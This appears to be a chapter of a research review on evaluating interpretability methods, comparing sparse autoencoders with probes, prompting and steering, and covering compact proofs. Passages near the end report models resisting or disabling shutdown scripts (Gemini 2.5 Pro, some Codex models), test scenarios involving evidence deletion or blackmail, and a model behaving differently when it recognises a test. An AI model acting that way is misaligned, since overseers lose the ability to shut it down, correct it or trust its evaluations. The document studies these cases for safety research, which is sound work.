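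Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which the two views led to different verdicts. Critics argued that a search for directions in a model's activations could find ones that work through a dormant pathway, one the model does not normally use. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and change the model's behaviour. A realist would say that an explanation relying on a dormant pathway is mistaken about the model, but this may not matter to a pragmatist who only wants to steer it.

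*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists that researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure errors. But once they have chosen, which explanation does best is a matter of fact. Pragmatists and realists therefore both have reason to check identifiability, which is whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Realists need it to do so before they can claim to have found the true algorithm.

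In practice, the disagreement matters less than whether the competing explanations make different predictions in cases someone cares about. If they predict the same outcome for every possible input and intervention, as the two forms of mechanics do, the choice between them matters little. If they agree only on the inputs tested so far, a pragmatist who wants to know how a model will behave in a new situation has the same reason as a realist to keep testing.

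### An SAE that missed refusal

Researchers often learn how far a result carries over by changing the data. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied how a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, refuses harmful requests. Earlier research had shown that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls refusal. Researchers find this direction the same way they find a steering vector, by comparing activations at the end of harmful and harmless instructions.

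Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of this model with identical settings, one on the Pile, which consists largely of web text, and the other on chat conversations. They then tested how many dictionary entries from each SAE it took to rebuild the refusal direction. A single entry from the chat SAE rebuilt the direction better than 32 entries from the web-text SAE.

The best entry in the chat SAE was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Its nearest equivalent in the web-text SAE responded to harmful subjects in general, including words such as "bomb". Removing the chat SAE's direction from the model also prevented refusals more effectively.

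Lee and colleagues cite this case as a feature that failed to generalise, but the researchers had changed the SAE's training text, and the SAE trained on web text had never captured refusal well. This is probably because harmful instructions are rare in web text, so an SAE with a limited dictionary gains little from an entry for them.

Kissane and colleagues measured each SAE's general quality by replacing the model's activations on chat text with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. The web-text SAE scored 95.1% and the chat SAE 96.2%. A researcher who saw only these scores would have had little reason to expect such a large difference on refusal.

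The experiment used only one small model and one SAE per dataset. SAEs trained with different seeds learn different entries, so some of the gap could be due to chance, although 32 entries against one is a large difference.

### Circuits that do not carry over

Researchers often find a circuit on one set of prompts and describe it as the model's mechanism for a task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether such circuits work on other versions of the same task. They used four tasks and three models, including Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters. In one task, the prompt says which object is in which box, then asks what a particular box contains. Variants changed the complexity, wording or subject matter without changing the task.

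The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, counting a failure only if faithfulness dropped by more than chance variation would explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 had circuits that worked in only one, and 7 had circuits that worked in neither.

The box task accounted for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, all nine pairs for a task of continuing a repeated sequence worked in both directions. Researchers therefore have to test separately for each task how far a circuit carries over.

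A high score on mixed data can hide these differences. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition and box questions, and the circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both, so someone who did not know about the mixture could have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

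To avoid this, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by which connections matter most for each, then look for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as proof of separate mechanisms.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found that different wordings of one task activated different circuits. In one case, a circuit that should have made the model favour plural verbs made it favour singular verbs when researchers applied it to another sentence. The paper suggests that researchers can be more confident in the effect of an intervention when the circuits for different wordings agree more closely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists other choices that change the circuit, including the discovery method, the measure of success and the position of the tokens.

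### Long reasoning and agent tasks

Researchers know much less about whether these methods work when a model reasons at length or acts as an agent. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most circuit studies have used small models such as GPT-2 and deliberately simple tasks. The circuit tests for names, sums and boxes all score an answer that follows a short prompt. An agent may write thousands of tokens, each dependent on the earlier ones, and may use tools and respond to the results.

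A good score on single tokens is weak evidence that a circuit explains a long piece of work, because small errors can build up. Suppose a circuit produces the same next token as the full model 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it matches the model for 100 tokens in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens, it is about one in 23,000. Some mismatches would be harmless changes of wording, but others could change the reasoning that follows.

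*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which a model's written reasoning did not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. Some newer models do part of their reasoning in activations without writing it out. Researchers proposed explanations of how these hidden "thoughts" shape the answer, but later experiments found that the thoughts often did not cause it. A method could therefore read a hidden thought correctly and still be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

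### What a statement of limits should contain

Sanchez and Yu's framework asks for success on many datasets, but even a long list of successes is hard to use if readers cannot tell where the method was not tried or did not work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a more complete report, which would cover:

- the behaviour, model and range of inputs that the researchers set out to explain
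- the kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured success
- how much of the behaviour the best explanation leaves unexplained
- how the result varies with seeds, data and analysis choices
- which null models they tried
- whether the claim is about description, prediction or cause, and which rival explanations remain

Much of this costs little. To estimate uncertainty, for example, researchers can resample activations that they have already saved.

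A fair statement about the box task might read, "In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit containing 5% of the connections recovers 93% of the model's preference for the right object when the question concerns the first object in the prompt, and 27% when it concerns the eighth. We replaced all other connections with their values on a different prompt, and another replacement might change both figures. We have not compared the circuit with one from a randomised network, and we do not know whether other circuits of this size would do as well."

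## Measuring usefulness against simpler methods

A method that gives stable results on many kinds of input may still not be worth using if a simpler method works just as well. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented example. Researchers built and refined them for more than a year before several teams systematically compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks, where the SAEs usually did worse.

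### How to run the comparison

The researcher starts with a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, such as picking out harmful requests. They first try baselines, the simpler or older methods that a new one must beat to be worth using, such as asking the model a question or training a linear probe. They then give the new method the same data and about the same amount of tuning, and measure how much it adds.

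Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, turned this into a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each available method is an arrow. For each dataset, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, a set of examples reserved for making choices. They then score that method on test data that played no part in the choice. They do this once with the new method in the quiver and once without it:

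gain = (test score of the method picked with the new one available) − (test score of the method picked without it)

Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both the validation data and the test data, while a probe built on an SAE scores 0.92 on validation and 0.88 on test. A researcher choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe, and the gain in test score would be 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02. An extra method can therefore make results worse, because researchers sometimes pick it when the ordinary probe would have done better on the test data. If they chose by test score instead, the gain could never be negative, and a worthless method would seem to help whenever it scored higher by chance.

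### What makes a good proxy task

Many interpretability researchers want to understand or control AI systems that do not exist yet. They need proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that they can do today, and they treat success at them as progress towards that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that researchers ask whether success at a proxy task would really convince them that they had come closer to the goal, and choose a different task if it would not.

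Three of the essay's examples appear below, each with a way in which success could mislead:

| Larger goal | Proxy task | How success could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Find hidden goals in future models | Plant a goal in a model and have other researchers look for it | Suspicious training documents may give the goal away |
| Detect deception in future models | Detect real cases of models lying, such as about having faked a test | The cases may not be deception |
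| Stop a model learning from a misleading cue that is in all its training data | Put a cue in every training example and stop the model learning it, without changing the data | The method may work only on simple cues |

A proxy task can also test a prediction. If a single direction controls a model's refusals, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. The essay advises researchers to state such results in terms of the model's behaviour. A researcher who adds a vector to the model and sees it commit blackmail more often has stronger evidence than one who says that an SAE feature "looks like test awareness".

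### Why SAEs spread, and what their builders measured

SAEs became popular as a possible solution to superposition, the suspected overlap of many patterns in the same numbers. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described resolving superposition as the foundation for his team's more ambitious aims. Later that year, two groups, one at Anthropic, showed that SAEs could extract features with clear meanings from small language models.

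Training SAEs required no labels, so they might reveal features nobody had thought to look for. They also seemed to offer a readable version of any activation, which would have made most other interpretability work easier. Sam Marks, who worked on the hidden-goal exercise in the section on known answers, recalls that many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia published automatically written labels for many of their dictionary entries.

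Researchers also kept improving the SAE design. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight versions published between October 2023 and December 2024. The researchers who developed these versions mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity, and how much the model's predictions worsened when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. These figures were easy to calculate and improve, and nobody had a list of a language model's true features to check against.

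A lower reconstruction error is hard to interpret unless it reaches zero. Google DeepMind's team wrote in hindsight that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make activations readable. Korznikov and colleagues later tested reconstruction error on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs as a basis for probes. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

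### Probing 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a newspaper had printed a headline on its front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, saved the last token's activation at one layer, and trained probes to answer the questions. The baselines were logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and four other common classifiers. For each baseline, they used the best of ten settings.

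The researchers limited the SAE probes to the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They expected this to help when the data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn chance patterns in the data.

The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the methods they could choose from slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also did not help on average when there were as few as two training examples, or when only 5% of the examples were "yes". An SAE probe did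 worse than logistic regression when the researchers corrupted the labels or changed the type of text. The main results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

One dictionary entry, labeled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the entry did not respond to the French phrase. A researcher who relied on the label would have expected it to work in both languages.

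Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text instead of only its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that also used the whole text and learned which tokens to give the most weight.

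The Anthropic researchers had applied the same operation to the baseline, taking the highest value of each number in the activation across all tokens instead of using only the last token. This works poorly because a single number in an activation usually has no clear meaning. Equal effort therefore means finding a good version of each method, even if that requires treating them differently. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

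### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on a practical task, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text added to get a model to comply with harmful requests). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. The prompts also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

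An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE entry could not properly separate the training examples. Probes that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On the new prompts, these probes scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes on the original activations, so the SAEs had discarded some relevant information. This loss does not explain the whole failure. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not represent it with a small set of entries.

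The linear probe's near-perfect score depends on the test set, since similar probes in the first section often flagged harmless prompts that sounded harmful. But the comparison between methods is fair in this respect, because the SAE probes were tested on the same prompts.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on 500 concepts and two Gemma models. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The other was to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

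score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method cannot do well by repeating "baseball" and ignoring the question.

The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
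| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Using labeled examples to choose an SAE entry, instead of relying on its published label, greatly improved detection, but only to about the level of counting words. It did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but worse than SAEs for steering, so a researcher who used it as the only steering baseline would have concluded that SAEs were good at steering.

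The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which should have given SAEs an advantage if the labels were right. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels account for part of the bad result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by relabeling SAE entries with the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each match. SAE steering then scored close to the LoRA figure from *AxBench*, though still below prompting.

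This is good evidence that many SAE directions steer well when researchers know what they represent. It is less certain that they match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, so LoRA might have too. A method that works well only on its 50 best concepts per forum is of limited use to someone who needs a particular concept.

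### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority

When Smith and colleagues released their results, they announced that their team would no longer prioritize basic SAE research. They said the probing results alone would not have been enough to justify the decision. Other researchers had found similar failures in steering and in making models forget selected knowledge, while SAE successes tended to involve simple concepts or contrived settings. One success was stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, finding useful tasks on which they beat the baselines should not be so hard.

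The evidence behind this decision partly overlaps. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both probing studies, and all three comparisons relied mainly on Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope SAEs. A fault in Gemma Scope would have affected all three comparisons. The Llama results of Kantamneni and colleagues make this less likely, because the SAEs used for them came from a different group.

Marks objected to treating the probing results as a test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable features, a probe limited to a few of those features might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments tested the broader idea that classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Nanda replied that he would have accepted SAE probes doing slightly worse, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed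 to find the right concepts.

Marks is right that the result does not show which assumption failed. Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have outperformed the simpler method. Still, the simpler method is clearly the better choice for detecting harmful requests.

Marks also draws different lessons from a strong baseline depending on whether it is itself an interpretability method. If it is, as when researchers study what a probe responds to, the result counts against SAEs but not against interpretability. If it isn't, as when researchers search the training data, interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task than they had thought. He counts an ordinary probe as a non-interpretability baseline when researchers use it only to classify texts and never examine its direction.

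### Where SAEs helped

SAEs have done better when researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are weaker tools for acting on known concepts but especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction explains most of the conflicting results.

An SAE helped Smith and colleagues while they were preparing their own experiment. One of the SAE entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any probes. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned to look for question marks and done worse on new prompts. The linear probe outscored the SAE in the experiment, but the SAE had contributed to that score.

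Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT text. An SAE entry that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it, too, responded most to punctuation. The simpler method could have revealed the flaw, but they thought of using it this way only after they had found the problem with the SAE.

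In a study of why models make up facts, researchers also found SAE features that seemed to be active only when the model had learned something about the person or thing in the text. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unfamiliar names, or answer "I don't know" to easy questions. Google DeepMind values this finding mainly as evidence that SAEs can help researchers discover things.

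Interpretability methods also need baselines when researchers use them to make discoveries. In the hidden-goal exercise, SAEs helped teams find the goal, but Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning later proved a good alternative. He thinks discovery accounts for perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value, and he is more interested in cases where researchers know about a problem but lack the data to isolate it. For example, his team had no examples labeled by gender, but used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. A simpler method, deleting gendered words, later did well on this task too. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects interpretability to help where no such shortcut exists.

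### Choosing a method for the Sonnet 4.5 audit

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 artificial scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers wanted to know how it would act if it were less aware of being tested, so they needed a direction for test awareness to subtract from its activations.

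The researchers tried 14 directions. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four were steering vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Making such a vector takes two short runs of the model, whereas SAE features require training an SAE first.

Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Some also increased misbehaviour, to at most 8% or 9% of the scenarios, still below the roughly 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Ten random SAE features of the same size as the chosen ones produced no misbehaviour, so the increase did not come just from disturbing the model. Google DeepMind reported that the best method was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. Its team found this striking because they would have predicted that SAEs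 would make such steering easier.

The audit did not compare the two methods under controlled conditions. A difference of three percentage points is three scenarios out of 100, which could easily be chance. Anthropic scaled the SAE features to a common size but did not scale the vectors from prompt pairs, so differences in strength may explain part of the result. In a separate set of longer tests, an SAE feature and a prompt-pair vector were both among the most effective.

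The results therefore do not show that prompt pairs are generally better, but they are a good reason to try a prompt pair first. If it works, a researcher may not need to train an SAE. Unlike prompt pairs, the SAEs let the researchers find four of the ten features without guessing beforehand what they represented. The researchers noticed these four because their activity on such tests had increased during training.

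### The case for judging all interpretability by tasks

In an essay drawing on these experiences, Google DeepMind's team says it once aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely but now considers that goal far out of reach. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and models often compensate when researchers remove a component, as GPT-2 does with its backup heads. Newer models also show behaviour worth explaining, such as recognising tests or resisting shutdown, so researchers can work on realistic problems now. The team does not ask others to abandon ambitious reverse-engineering, but wants them to judge such work by its success on tasks rather than by reconstruction error.

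The team recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and moving to complex methods only when these fail. Its example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

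The simple explanation did not cover every model. The essay mentions later tests by another group, Palisade, in which some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. These results are a reason to repeat quick tests on each new model, though they do not undermine the explanation of Gemini.

For open-ended research, the essay suggests exploring freely for a fixed period (about two weeks for the team) and then looking for a task that could confirm the findings. Jack Lindsey, who led the work on Sonnet 4.5, puts less emphasis on tasks because he finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not much help during the research. The work on test awareness began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model to think it was in real use.

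### Objections

Critics of proxy tasks can point to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people try hard to raise their scores on it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people without writing down its plan. The company's essay recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies, test on different data and replace any task that no longer tracks the goal.

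This advice is sensible, but researchers may not notice when a task stops tracking a goal they cannot measure. Keeping part of the test secret, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does, makes it harder to tune a method to that test, but does not help if the task was a poor proxy from the start. Dropping practical tasks would not avoid the problem either, since reconstruction error was also a proxy, and researchers spent more than a year reducing it.

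Another objection is that important theories often have no foreseeable use. In a comment on the essay, one reader asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before working them out. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, similarly points out that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption depended on it. He compares AI researchers who dismiss theory to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. Potts also helped create *AxBench*, so a researcher can value theory and still insist on strong baselines.

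Google DeepMind's team agrees that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it, but argues that it already attracts more people than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a list of neglected fields that later proved useful leaves out the ones that never did. Newton could not have foreseen the uses of mechanics, but he could calculate orbits and compare them with observations. Such predictions fit the essay's broad definition of a proxy task, so his theory would have passed such a test. The objection is stronger against a narrower policy of funding only work with an immediate application.

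*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply published the same month, defends trying to understand networks fully. It argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on, and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that remain faithful to the model. Potts shares this long-term optimism, but wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story in AI safety to point to. When a version of GPT-4o became too flattering, people detected the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knew, no analysis of its circuits helped to fix it.

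The remaining objection is that a tool can improve a score without helping anyone understand the model better. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, the vectors changed how often the model misbehaved, but Anthropic could not rule out that they also contained something related to ethical behaviour. If they did, reduced test awareness would not be the only cause of the extra misbehaviour. The researchers thought this unlikely because the prompts did not mention good or bad conduct, but they could not tell from the score alone.

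Google DeepMind replies that researchers can choose tasks that require understanding, such as finding a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving people. If an explanation of the model correctly predicts which change will work, that supports the explanation, especially if rival explanations predict something else. When a method succeeds on an ordinary detection or steering task, researchers have a good reason to use it for that task, but not to accept its account of the model. A method that performs worse than prompting may still describe the model correctly, since prompting a model to write about baseball doesn't show how the model represents the game.

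## Deciding when the criteria conflict

Few methods are best on every criterion, so anyone choosing between them has to decide which shortcomings to accept. For example, prompting worked better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for steering, but SAEs sometimes helped researchers find features and flaws in the data that they had not thought to look for.

### Accuracy and sparsity

An SAE's designer trades sparsity against accuracy by setting λ in the training formula. A larger λ penalises active entries more heavily, so the SAE uses fewer entries for each activation but rebuilds it less accurately. Suppose a researcher trains three SAEs on the same layer. SAE A uses 20 active entries per token and leaves 12% of the variation unexplained, B uses 60 and leaves 7%, and C uses 60 and leaves 10%. B is a better choice than C because it is equally sparse and more accurate. A and B are both on the Pareto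 frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one criterion and at least as good on the others.

Choosing between A and B requires a judgement about how much accuracy is worth. Researchers should first check whether they can improve one criterion with little loss in the other. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes such a case with crosscoders, which are relatives of the SAE that use one dictionary for several layers. The researchers trained crosscoders on a small story-writing model and penalised them for letting many dictionary entries contribute to the same neuron. The penalty raised the largest entry's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 80% increased the error by 20%.

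That 20% figure depends on the measure of accuracy. The researchers also inserted the rebuilt activations into the model and checked how well it still predicted text. By this measure, the crosscoder with the 80% share kept only half of the original crosscoder's fidelity in the middle layer.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, improved accuracy and sparsity together. They wanted SAEs to remain accurate when someone rewords a sentence with synonyms. For a range of activations around each sentence, they used verification software to prove an upper limit on the SAE's error. Retraining one of GPT-2's SAEs using this limit reduced the limit by about 90% and the average number of active entries by 81%, to 13.9. The original SAE had therefore been far from the frontier, at least for reworded text.

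Stability was harder to achieve. The researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active entries for a sentence would stay in the top 20 after rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff also point out that an SAE with the same entries active for every input would be perfectly stable but useless, so researchers should establish accuracy before crediting consistency.

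### Which kind of simplicity

Two SAEs can be equally sparse without being equally concise. Identifying 20 active entries takes 280 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 entries (log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits each) but 400 bits in a dictionary of 1,048,576 (20 bits each).

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the SAE's account of an activation. A rough upper limit is:

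description length = L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

Here L₀ is the number of active entries, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits used to record how active each entry is. For a published GPT-2 SAE with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and B = 7, this gives about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The SAE's description is much shorter, but it loses some information.

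At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one entry would be active for each text, so this would be the ideal SAE if judged by sparsity alone, but it would explain nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they multiplied B by log₂ D, whereas their formula adds them and gives about 2,006 bits. Their conclusion still holds, because 2,006 is also more than 1,405.

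To choose an SAE this way, a researcher sets the largest acceptable error, trains many SAEs that meet it and keeps the one with the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, narrow ones with many active entries learned small fragments of digits, and very wide, sparse ones learned near-copies of whole digits from the data. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which can be reused in many digits.

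Description length also gives a rule for when to split a feature. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and 10% are about law. An SAE could have two entries, one for French and one for law, or three, for French legal texts, other French texts and other legal texts. Sparsity always favours splitting, because a French legal text then activates one entry instead of two, which lowers the average number of active entries.

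The number of bits depends on how often the topics occur together. If they are unrelated, 1% of texts are about French law. Recording which entries are active then takes an average of 0.94 bits per text with two entries and 0.95 with three, so giving French law its own entry is slightly worse. If 8% of texts are about French law, the figures are 0.94 and 0.69, so it should have its own entry.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi later wrote that description length had "solved" the problems of splitting and dictionary size. That claim is too strong for the evidence in the 2024 paper, which consists of the digits experiment and small worked examples like the one about French law. The method also doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and simplicity, because the researcher must still decide how much error to accept. Finding the best SAE requires training many of them, which would be expensive for a large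 language model.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof tests the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation together. Someone who understands a model should be able to guarantee its performance without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers, each trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

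There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run a model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. It is also impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

The researchers found that their models worked in two steps. The attention step gave more weight to larger numbers, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The model then copied whatever it attended to most. The researchers turned this explanation into a guarantee roughly as follows:

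1. They used the explanation to group inputs that the model should treat alike.
2. For each group, they worked out how far the model's score for the right answer exceeded its score for any wrong one.
3. Where the explanation left something out, they assumed the value that would hurt the model most.
4. If the right answer still won, they counted the whole group as correct. Otherwise they counted it as wrong.

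The model's accuracy is guaranteed to be at least the share of inputs counted as correct. A bad explanation makes this minimum low, but it is still valid. In their study of networks that combine shuffles, Wu and colleagues explicitly required the checking program to return a valid minimum whatever explanation they gave it.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Three of them show the price of a short proof:

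| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (brute force) | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| The model's division into separate parts | 95.31% | about 2²⁵ |
| The division and an account of what the parts do | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they replace more calculations with worst-case assumptions, which add up. Suppose an explanation has ten small errors, each of which could change the right answer's lead by 0.3 in either direction. In practice they would mostly cancel out, for a total of about 1, but a proof has to allow for all ten going the wrong way, for a total of 3.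 If the right answer leads by 2, the model will usually be right, but the proof has to count the input as wrong.

Guarantees also depended on how well the explanation fitted the model. Some proofs treated the attention step as if it depended only on the size of each number, and among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models where this was closer to the truth. Compact proofs can therefore help researchers compare two explanations without first agreeing on how to weigh accuracy against simplicity. By this measure, the better explanation gives a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation.

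The technique has scaled slowly. The original models had only attention steps. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to the other main part of a transformer layer, the small network that transforms each position separately, in models trained on clock arithmetic. Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* showed how to build a proof from a crosscoder instead, which could in principle automate the work. The resulting guarantees were informative for one of these small networks within a model, but not for the whole model.

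One option is to accept an estimate instead of a guarantee, as Gross and colleagues suggested. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. For the same amount of computation, their error was in some cases over 100 times smaller than the error from averaging over sampled inputs. The advantage was larger for rare outputs, which matters for safety because sampling may miss a rare failure. But these networks had random weights, and training creates structure that could make the estimates worse.

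Even a perfect compact proof would cover only properties that someone can specify exactly. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to specify, but nobody has defined "does not deceive the user" as precisely.

### When a circuit cannot meet all three requirements

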